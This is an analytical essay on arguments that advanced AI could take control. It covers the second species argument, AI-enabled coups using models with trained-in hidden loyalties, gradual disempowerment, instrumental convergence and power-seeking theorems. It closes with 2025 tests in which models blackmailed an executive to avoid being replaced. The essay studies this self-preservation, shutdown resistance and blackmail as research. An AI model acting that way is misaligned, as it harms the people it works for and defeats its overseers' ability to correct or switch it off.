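Alan Turing reached this conclusion in a lecture in Manchester in 1951. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so once they had started to think they would soon overtake human abilities, and "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Those are reasons to expect very able machines, but they don't explain why such machines would take control.

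The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, quotes Turing's remark and restates the reasoning as a problem: intelligence gives humans power over other species, and humans are going to build systems with superhuman intelligence, so humans will have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* calls this the gorilla problem. A Cato Institute review of the book quotes his description of a species with essentially no future beyond what humans allow it.

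Turing predicted that machines would take control but did not explain why. Russell believes they would do so because people had given them fixed objectives that did not match human benefit. This version of the argument depends on specification error, so solving that problem would undermine it.

The name "second species" comes from Ngo's 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo's short statement of the argument includes the condition "If they don't want to obey us", and the full version has four premises: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, those systems will pursue large-scale goals, the goals will be misaligned, and such systems would gain control of humanity's future. Ngo was most confident that the systems would be highly intelligent and least confident in the premise about motivation, that they would pursue large-scale goals of their own. He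 also noted that humans had needed "our relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares building agents much more intelligent than humans to playing with fire. He calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight" and uses it only as background for a longer argument, in which some AI systems seek power because of problems with their objectives. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes a much shorter version from 2024, in which Carlsmith says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and comments, "That's scary". This version gives a reason for caution but includes no prediction of what the second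 species would do.

### Does greater intelligence bring control?

The review of the argument by AI Impacts lists three objections, all of which question whether intelligence explains who controls whom.

Humans may owe their dominant position more to culture than to individual intelligence, because they can communicate, store what they learn and build on the work of earlier generations. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

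The best reply is that AI systems could have culture too. Developers train today's models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models start with much of what people have recorded. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could form groups and create technology, and that copying them or passing information between them is much easier than with brains. I think this reply succeeds, but it changes what we should worry about. A large population of AI systems with money, laboratories and communications would be a more serious rival than one brilliant machine with no tools, which would be rather like a human alone in a forest. People would have to give the AI systems most of those things, at least at first, so they have a say that gorillas never had.

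Another objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not seem to dominate them. Carlsmith makes the same point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Even humans have limited control over other species. For example, it is hard to rid a city of rats.

The best reply is that intelligence brings little control until a species can plan far ahead, cooperate in large numbers and accumulate technology, which elephants never could. Ngo's wording already allows for this, because it refers to the types of tasks by which humans "maintain and exert" control, not to intelligence in general. It also answers a related objection from AI Impacts, that a calculator is better than any human at sums yet has no power over anyone. Carlsmith's list of the abilities that matter includes scientific research, military and political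 strategy, engineering and persuasion.

But the reply leaves the argument with very little historical evidence. If only one species has ever passed the threshold, we have one example of what happens when a species passes it and almost none of what happens when a more capable species then appears. The Neanderthals are perhaps the closest case, and researchers still disagree about why they died out. The claim that abilities far above the human level would bring further control therefore has to rest on other evidence. Carlsmith points to the physical limits of the brain. A neuron fires at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock can run about ten million times faster. This is a good reason to think that abilities could go far beyond the human level, though faster hardware does not by itself make a system better at strategy.

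The remaining objection is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones but do not usually wipe them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent.

The argument predicts a loss of control and need not predict extinction. Colonised peoples did lose control, often for generations. But colonial rulers depended on local labour, taxes and soldiers, which gave the colonised something to withhold. Indigenous peoples fared much worse in much of North America and Australia, where settlers mainly wanted land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even the most harmful regimes relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that these regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. AI systems that could run an economy by themselves would not depend on people in this way.

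Still, the objection is right that a gap in power alone doesn't determine how the stronger side will behave, because that also depends on what it wants and whom it needs.

Carlsmith thinks a more important weakness in the comparison than these is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI systems. He does not claim that this control will be good enough, but it counts against treating the outcome as inevitable, and it is the reason steering might work.

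### "Could" and "would"

France could probably overrun Luxembourg within days. Nobody concludes that it will, because we know a fair amount about what France wants and what holds it back. The second species argument makes a similar jump from ability to action, and we can see it by writing out the missing step:

1. AI systems will become far more capable than humans at the tasks that give power.
2. So AI systems could take control from humans.
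3. Something will lead them to take it, or lead people to give it up.
4. So AI systems will control the future, unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it.

The removal test removes the claim that something will lead to a change of control, because a mechanism would be needed to explain it. The remaining argument still shows that control could change, but not that it would. The strong version in Ngo's 2019 list is borderline because it combines these two claims in one sentence.

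Several well-known statements of the argument assume the missing step without drawing attention to it. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that two species will have conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. This assumes that AI will want to be dominant. Bostrom asked in 2015 why chimpanzees had not flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that humans are intelligent adversaries who anticipate threats. His answer is a good reason to doubt that people could stop a superintelligent system that resisted them, but it doesn't show that the system would resist. Many writers fill this gap by claiming that most goals give a motive to seek power, which is a separate argument with its own problems.

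Even if the argument shows only that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, not that it would, that is enough to justify some effort at prevention. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo borrows an analogy from Russell. If humanity received a message saying that aliens would land sometime in the next century, people might doubt the message or doubt that the aliens were hostile, but it would be foolish not to prepare. Ngo also warns against stretching the analogy. Ngo thinks it misleading to say that AI safety work should be a major priority even if the probability of catastrophe is much less than 1%, partly because so low a figure would suggest that the field's basic concepts were confused. How much effort is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

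The weaker conclusion is also more useful in practice than the argument from size. If AI systems could take control, it makes sense to find out what they are inclined to do, limit what they can reach, and make sure people can switch them off. None of these measures depends on a particular theory of how a bad motive would arise. But they all guard against AI systems that act against the people in charge, and humanity could also lose control in ways that don't involve such systems.

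### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gives a thought experiment that helps separate the possibilities. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do with a computer and an internet connection, and can work by itself for days or weeks. Its developers can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

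He asks the reader to imagine that such a country appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants and the ability to take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. He then asks what the reader, as national security adviser of a major state, should worry about.

Amodei's first worry, "autonomy risks", is that the country may be hostile. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Its lack of a body would not protect anyone for long, because it could take over robots or design new ones, and people already get a lot done through others they never meet. He says the key question is whether it would choose to take over. He defends a moderate argument based on how many things can go wrong, and rejects both the view that trained systems could never do such a thing and the view that training will inevitably make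 them seek power.

This worry needs AI systems with goals that their developers do not want. The other four do not.

Under "misuse for destruction", the geniuses follow instructions like mercenaries, and terrorists hire some of them, so the motive comes from the terrorists. AI Impacts discusses a similar argument about catastrophic tools and makes two objections, neither of which depends on the AI's goals. The existence of a dangerous technology does not make its use highly likely, and technologies destructive enough to threaten human survival may not be feasible soon.

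Amodei then supposes that a dictator or a rogue company built the country and controls it. He calls this danger "misuse for seizing power", and again the geniuses may be perfectly obedient. A system that reliably did whatever its owner wanted would worsen both this danger and the danger from terrorists, unless it also refused some orders.

"Economic disruption" could happen without anyone intending harm. The country trades peacefully but is so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands. The last worry, "indirect effects", is that the new technology and productivity will change the world so quickly that some changes are radically destabilising. This worry is the vaguest of the five and the closest to the argument from size, but it still needs some account of what would become unstable.

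Four of the worries would therefore remain even if the problem of unwanted goals were completely solved. They are still mechanism-specific, because each relies on a different mechanism to get from what could happen to what would happen: terrorists, a ruler's ambition, the labour market or the strain of rapid change. Each would fail if its mechanism turned out not to operate.

The word "country" also makes a takeover easier to imagine than the description of the technology strictly warrants, because a country has a government that can direct its citizens towards one end. Millions of copies of a model working for thousands of different customers would be more like a large workforce, and their abilities would not amount to control unless they coordinated or someone directed them all. Amodei does allow for copies that act independently as well as copies that cooperate, and he says the analogy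 is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something very strange.

### People who use AI to seize power

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to follow his orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and engineers have to keep the lights on. Any of them may refuse or give the plan away. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. The process would go roughly like this:

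1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and technical experts, and armies and governments adopt them because they are better or cheaper.
2. A small group gets control of enough of these systems. A head of state might insist on systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company might train a hidden loyalty into models that other organisations then use. Or the leaders of a company might keep its most capable systems to themselves and set them to work on strategy, hacking or weapons.
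3. The group tries to seize power, and its AI systems carry out orders that people might have refused.
4. Once in power, the group has much less to fear from strikes and mutinies, because it no longer depends on the people who might take part in them.

In most versions of this process, the AI systems do what the people in charge of them want. A hidden loyalty is a mixed case, because the model follows the instructions of the person who tampered with it and acts against everyone else responsible for it. Whether we call such a model misaligned depends on whose intentions count, but either way a person planned to seize power.

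The mechanism here is political. Ambitious people use AI to stage a coup, and they succeed because they no longer need other people's cooperation. Without the claim that someone will try, the argument shows only that AI would make a coup easier. That claim is much easier to support than the claim that a superintelligent AI would try to seize power, because many people have tried throughout history and we have no comparable record for superintelligent AI.

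AI Impacts considers a broader argument of this type, that AI may give some people the power to bring about futures that most others would consider catastrophic. It objects that the same could be said of anything that empowers humans, so the argument does not show that AI is unusually dangerous. This objection is fair against the broad argument but less convincing against the account of a coup. Tanks and radios still needed soldiers to operate them, and soldiers can change sides. If AI replaced the soldiers, the people attempting a coup would no longer depend on them.

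A better objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI as well. If courts, parliaments and rival parts of the army used comparable systems, a would-be dictator might gain no advantage. The argument therefore depends on a few people getting well ahead of everyone else in AI, or on a government putting its whole security force under one person's command. It is stronger if AI develops very fast and weaker if Narayanan is right that organisations adopt it slowly.

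A coup of this kind could also lead to the takeover that Amodei describes in his first worry. Someone who has replaced human helpers with AI systems has few people left to check what the systems are doing, so systems with unwanted goals would be well placed to keep the power for themselves.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, a process in which humans lose power without anyone having to seize it. They start from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need human work and thought to function, which has kept them roughly in line with human interests without anyone having to arrange it. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because we have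 never seen these institutions function without human work and thought.

They use coffee as an example. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, transport workers and baristas all do their part, mostly for their own benefit. The system responds to the customer's wants because the customer has money, which comes mainly from useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour.

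Suppose that AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work. A company that insists on human staff and careful human supervision would then lose ground to competitors that do not. A company can also copy a trained AI system but has to train each new employee, and employing people brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. People who expect a machine to take over a skill also have less reason to spend years learning it, which makes the machine more necessary when it arrives.

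As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits also has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive or feel represented. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the companies that gain from AI can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which brings them still more wealth. None of these steps requires AI systems to plan a takeover together.

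Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, through investments or government payments, but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and traces one pathway from displaced labour to people who cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk has to happen after developers build the systems, in how society uses AI and provides for people.

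The mechanism is economic and political, and the argument fails without the premise that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. Better training of individual AI systems would not remove the problem, which could arise even if a system did exactly what its owner asked at every stage. Kulveit and colleagues use "misaligned" to describe an institution, the economy.

That central premise is plausible but hard to test. Oil-rich states are a partial comparison, because a government with oil revenue needs little from its taxpayers. Several such states spend generously on their citizens but give them very little say. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are another partial exception, since they keep their votes and property after they stop working, but they live in societies that still depend on other people's work. Neither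 case shows what would happen if almost nobody's labour was needed.

AI Impacts also gives a reason for optimism about a related argument, that people will lose control by leaving most decisions to more competent AI systems. People don't generally become powerless by owning software that far outperforms them at its job, and they can keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make them compete for users. This reasoning holds as long as people are the customers who matter. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where they no longer are, so the objection is strongest in the early stages.

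Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main driver of events and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, but he argues from history that people would probably notice, organise and fight back. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Their reactions will also depend on what they believe about AI, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

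Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so the charge that they ignore it is a little unfair. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure from each part of society would weaken resistance in the others. But Jedlička is right that their reasons why resistance might fail are some way short of showing that it would. Expectations could weaken or strengthen resistance, since a worker who expects to be replaced may give up on training or may join a protest movement. Resistance is also likely to work best early, while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. If people start to object only after they have lost most of their bargaining power, Kulveit and colleagues have the better case.

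In 2020 Ngo put little credence in arguments about harmful structural changes because hardly anyone had investigated them in depth. Kulveit and colleagues have since supplied much of the missing detail, and critics such as Jedlička can now dispute specific steps. The argument is still about incentives and includes no estimate of how strong each feedback would be.

### When people are no longer needed

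AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment both require AI to replace people on a huge scale. In a coup, AI would replace soldiers and officials who might disobey, while in gradual disempowerment it would replace most workers. Both arguments would be much weaker if AI systems remained too unreliable to work without human help, however capable the systems were at their best. The arguments should therefore not count as fully independent reasons for concern.

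They also suggest some of the same precautions. A government could keep people in the jobs where they can stop an unlawful order, such as those in the army, the courts and the companies that train AI systems. That would make a coup harder and keep the state partly dependent on its citizens. But if AI systems did those jobs better, the government would have to accept a weaker army and slower courts, and a rival government might not be willing to do the same.

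## The argument from instrumental convergence

The second species argument does not explain why AI systems that could take control would actually do so. The usual explanation is that they would need no hatred of people and no wish to rule, because power is useful for almost any goal:

1. Some advanced AI systems will have goals and will plan how to reach them.
2. Whatever those goals are, staying switched on and gaining resources will usually help.
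3. So these systems will try to stay on and gain resources, unless someone prevents it.
4. If they are much more capable than people, they will end up with the power and people will lose it.

If this is right, people should make a serious effort to steer AI even if they cannot predict future systems' goals. The argument fails the removal test because it needs the claim about useful means, so its support for steering depends on how strong that claim is.

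### Drives and useful means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim was therefore about what happens if designers don't intervene, and he thought careful design could lead to a good outcome.

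Omohundro (2016) later gave a shorter case for self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He argues that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it plays no chess when it is off.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name and combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An extremely intelligent system might care only about calculating the digits of pi, but it would still have reasons to preserve itself, keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent, develop better technology and gain resources, so we could predict something about its behaviour. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most adults, for example, file a tax return to stay out of trouble,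 not because they have an urge to do it.

Even with a modest goal, such a system might keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check again and again that there were 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the system would never have a reason to stop if it lost nothing by using resources and had no better use for them.

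Bostrom also gave several reasons why an agent might not find these means useful. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much knowledge of its own. An agent might change its goals on purpose, for example to convince others that it will keep a bargain. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort without technology that makes it easy, or when rivals of similar strength already hold them. His most alarming conclusions concern a system with no serious rivals, and he admits that competition between several powerful systems complicates the picture in ways nobody fully understands.

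### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report builds instrumental convergence into a longer argument and assigns a probability to each step. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The table lists Carlsmith's probabilities, each of which assumes that the claims above it are true.

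| Claim about the years up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It will become possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% |
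| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%, an estimate he later raised to more than 10%. The result is sensitive to these inputs, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The product also leaves out catastrophes that do not fit all six premises, such as those in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

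Instrumental convergence supports the claims about how hard it is to build safe systems and how often systems will seek power. In Carlsmith's narrow formulation, if an advanced system sometimes makes plans in pursuit of a goal its designers did not intend, we should expect that, by default, it will also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. Not all bad behaviour is power-seeking. If a system running an electricity grid wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns during a storm, it may do serious harm, but it is not trying to gain anything. It would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it.

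Changing Carlsmith's numbers shows how much his conclusion depends on the mechanism. If convergence turned out to be weak, and the chance of damaging power-seeking was 10% instead of 65%, the total risk would fall from about 5% to about 0.8%. If the claim about difficulty also fell from 40% to 10%, the total would be about 0.2%. A one in 500 risk of losing everything could still justify some effort, but the case for it would be much weaker than at one in 20.

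Carlsmith treats convergence as an empirical claim and offers a small piece of evidence. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world containing movable blocks and ramps. The hiders got rewards only for staying unseen and the seekers only for seeing them, but both learned to control the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to get in. But the world was tiny and the objects were part of the game, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent would break rules to get resources.

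People seem to be a counterexample, since most do not spend their lives trying to get power. Carlsmith answers that this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Few people think it worthwhile to try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. His answer is convincing about money that is easy to get and hurts no one, but less so about power that a person could get only by doing something terrible.

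### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that power would help with many goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim he defines, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

The chess example supports Goal Realization, and the hide-and-seek agents give some support to Goal Pursuit in a very simple setting. Neither shows that an agent would sacrifice everything else for power.

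Some researchers have tried to make the case more rigorous with mathematics. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

### The theorem

For example, suppose an agent has to choose among four outcomes. In one it is switched off, and in the other three, A, B and C, it stays on. Each outcome has a different reward of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the agent chooses the one with the highest reward.

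There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards. Being switched off gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three rewards can go to A, B and C in any order. In the remaining 18, the best outcome is A, B or C, so the agent stays on. The agent therefore stays on in three quarters of the assignments, although we have assumed nothing about what it likes. If staying on made 99 outcomes available, the share would be 99%.

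Turner and colleagues prove something similar for a much wider class of problems, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from following the best possible plan from *s*, with later rewards scaled down by γ. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

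In the small example, suppose all 24 assignments are equally likely. An agent that is off and has to stay off has a power of 2.5, the average of the four rewards. An agent at a junction from which it can go to A, B or C and stay there has a power of 3.75, because the best of the three is worth 4 in three quarters of the assignments and 3 in the rest. "Power" here therefore means how well placed an agent is to get whatever it turns out to want.

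The theorem compares a state that leads to many futures with one that leads to fewer. It applies when the larger set of futures contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that the two would match if some of the states swapped labels. For any beliefs about the agent's rewards, if we consider every way of reassigning those rewards among the states, the state with more futures has more power in at least as many cases as not. A related theorem says that, under some further conditions, moving towards the larger set is the best choice at least as often as moving towards the smaller one.

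These models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. It offers a single future, so most ways of assigning rewards favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense if they cared enough about the distant future.

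### Dreamland

Thorstad responds with a thought experiment in which designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave, and nothing it does there, such as counting sheep, affects the outside world.

If we replace shutdown with five Dreamland states, the same reasoning that favoured avoiding shutdown favours entering Dreamland. There are now eight outcomes, five in Dreamland and three outside. The highest reward is equally likely to be on any of the eight, so five eighths of the assignments, or 25,200 out of 40,320, favour going into Dreamland.

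Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two ways to respond, and neither helps them. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then teaching agents about Dreamland would easily fix the danger. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would realise that counting sheep in one room is much the same as counting them in another, and treat all five states as a single outcome. But then we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states, so we can't predict that it will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is one state and staying on is many.

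The chess machine still seems to have a reason to avoid Dreamland, since nobody plays chess there, and developers do train systems for tasks in the outside world. But this defence of Omohundro's argument about chess uses information about the goal, so it gives up the theorem's main attraction, which was that it needed no such information.

### Most rewards are not most agents

We also can't learn much about how likely each assignment is by counting them. Thorstad gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had those values.

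Adding more crimes doesn't change this. If the man could also blackmail or murder her, there are four outcomes and 24 ways to distribute his four values among them. Helping is the best option in six of these, and a crime is best in the other 18. The same counts seemed to show that an agent would probably resist shutdown, yet nobody would conclude that the man has a three-in-four chance of being a criminal, because he didn't get his values at random from his upbringing. Developers don't select an AI system's goals at random either.

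In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to include training in the mathematics. They assume that the agent learned one of the goals that would have earned the rewards it received in training, then put it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training has not fixed how much the agent values states it has never met, so the counting argument applies to those values. They prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

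This is an improvement, because it explains how an agent that behaved well in training could easily have ended up with values that favour staying on. But it still treats the values the agent assigns to unfamiliar states as more or less arbitrary. A person who has learned to be kind to friends and neighbours will usually also think it wrong to rob a frail stranger. Experiments are needed to find out how far AI systems extend what they have learned in similarly sensible ways. Developers can also include shutdown in training, so that it is no longer unfamiliar.

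Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that these models make agents "very wise, and very foolish", clever enough to defeat humanity but with no grasp of the reasons against doing so. Even existing language models can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, and a superintelligent system should do at least as well.

The obvious answer is that understanding morality is different from caring about it. Carlsmith observes that an AI system built to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even after it learned what people mean by "good" and "right". Thorstad accepts the distinction but says that someone still has to argue that superintelligent systems would not care. Since nearly everyone's moral motivation is imperfect, that person would also have to show that the systems' motivation would be bad enough to permit the disempowerment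 of humanity. The orthogonality thesis can't show this, because it is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. We would have to look at how training shapes motives.

### Staying on is not taking over

Thorstad's remaining objection is that even if the theorem did show that most agents would resist shutdown, this would be the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown matters most in answering people who say they could simply switch off an AI system that was trying to take over. It helps explain why such a system might succeed, but not why it would try to take over.

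Turner and colleagues' conjecture about gathering resources was meant to connect the two, but they say little to defend it. One possible defence is that agents would take as much as they could to keep their options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent that places some value on open options also need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

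The theorem uses "power" in a special sense, so its conclusion that agents will seek power is also not enough to defend the argument. An agent whose only goal is to save the whales gains power in this sense whenever it becomes better able to save them, and this need not leave people worse off.

Thorstad could have said more about cases in which resisting shutdown itself leads to conflict. If people are determined to switch a system off, and it is determined to stay on, it can succeed only by getting some control over what they do. How much control it would need depends on the circumstances, which could range from hiding from one engineer to overpowering every government. We can't infer from the theorem how often a system with the smaller aim would come to pursue the larger one.

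### What follows if we know nothing about the goals

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow examines what an intelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about what it wanted. He finds that even with randomly selected desires, a rational agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. Thorstad's summary of the finished paper adds a bias towards keeping options open.

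This partly supports Bostrom, whose list included protecting goals. But the biases are few, and they don't include one toward gaining power over people. A bias is also not enough to predict what an agent will do. If random desires made an agent slightly more likely to choose one option than another, many agents would still choose the other. Thorstad concludes that strong claims about power-seeking need substantial assumptions about how agents think, what they want and how people train them.

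Christian Tarsney is more favourable to the argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not help us much to predict behaviour. One difficulty is that we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, controlling a bank would give more power to an agent that wanted to buy paintings, while controlling a laboratory would give more power to one that wanted to cure a disease.

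The difficulty shrinks as power grows. Someone who controlled everything would have both the bank and the laboratory, so they could buy paintings or cure diseases. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

So the argument depends on how capable AI systems are compared with everyone else, not just on their goals. It would be strongest for a system that had no equals. Unfortunately, the systems we can study now are surrounded by equals, and the argument would be weakest for them.

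### When taking power would make sense

Carlsmith reaches a similar view in a later essay about when to worry about AI systems going "rogue". He says that people often leave instrumental convergence too vague, as he did in some of his earlier work. He argues that some incentive to seek power isn't enough to produce the behaviour that worries him, and he sets out three kinds of conditions for that behaviour.

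Some of the argument's conditions concern the system's ability to act as an agent. It has to search for plans and act on them, stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and consider plans that involve going rogue. Others concern its motives. It has to care about effects in the world, and about effects far enough in the future for power to be useful. For a system with ten minutes to finish some code, breaking into more computers may take too long to be worthwhile. Carlsmith expects these conditions, or something close to them, to hold by default, because companies want AI systems that can run long projects.

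The remaining condition is that going rogue has to be the system's best option, all things considered. Carlsmith is much less sure about this one. He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to lie, steal and spend her life in hiding. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life (*S*), how much she wants the money in those circumstances (*A*), how much she minds what she would have to do to get it (*I*), and how bad it would be to fail (*F*). If *p* is her chance of success, his framework amounts roughly to saying that she will steal when

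*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Suppose she values her present life at 10, the money at 30, lying and stealing at −10, and a failed attempt at −40. With an even chance of success, stealing has an expected value of 0.5 × (30 − 10) − 0.5 × 40 = −10. This is less than 10, so she keeps her job even though she values the money three times as much as her present life.

Now suppose that she is 99% certain to succeed and has found a method that hardly troubles her conscience, so that it subtracts only 1 from the value of stealing instead of 10. Stealing is then worth about 28. Even if the money was worth only 12 to her, slightly more than her present life, stealing would be worth about 10.5 and would still be the better choice. When success is easy and there are many ways to achieve it, a very weak preference for having power is enough to make seeking it worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks this is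 why the classic arguments seemed so strong, since they were mostly about a superintelligent system that could take over the world very easily.

Even then, Thorstad's objection has some force. He refrains from robbing a bank for reasons other than the risk of getting caught. An agent that thought it wrong to take power from people by any method would have a large *I* whichever method it chose, and it might place little value on a world it ruled. Carlsmith would reply that a system with a huge choice of methods can probably find one that its scruples don't cover. Whether it can find one depends on whether training gives it a broad concern for people or only an aversion to particular acts.

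The framework is useful for steering because it suggests more than one way to prevent a takeover. Developers can try to shape a system's motivations, which Carlsmith calls motivation control, or limit what it is able to do, which he calls option control. To prevent crime, people likewise teach children that stealing is wrong and lock their doors. Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid a situation in which a single AI system could easily take over. He is less hopeful about avoiding a situation in which humanity's safety depends on several powerful systems being unwilling or unable to take over, because the main check on one such system may be the others.

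### Tests on language models

In 2025, several groups tested whether language models would act to avoid being switched off or replaced. The models they used are no longer the most capable, so their rates of bad behaviour are not a guide to current systems. But the designs of the experiments show what evidence for convergence might look like, and what else can produce the same behaviour.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model controlled a company's email and had instructions to advance American industrial competitiveness, a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1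 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

These figures come from experiments in which the researchers had deliberately closed off most of the harmless options. In Carlsmith's terms, they made the model's alternative to going rogue look bad and gave it an easy path to success. The results show that the models were capable of such behaviour under pressure, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

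The versions in which Anthropic changed one feature at a time are more informative. The model almost never behaved harmfully when it faced neither replacement nor a conflict between its goal and the company's plans, but either pressure alone could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, since a system has no reason to resist when neither it nor its goal is threatened.

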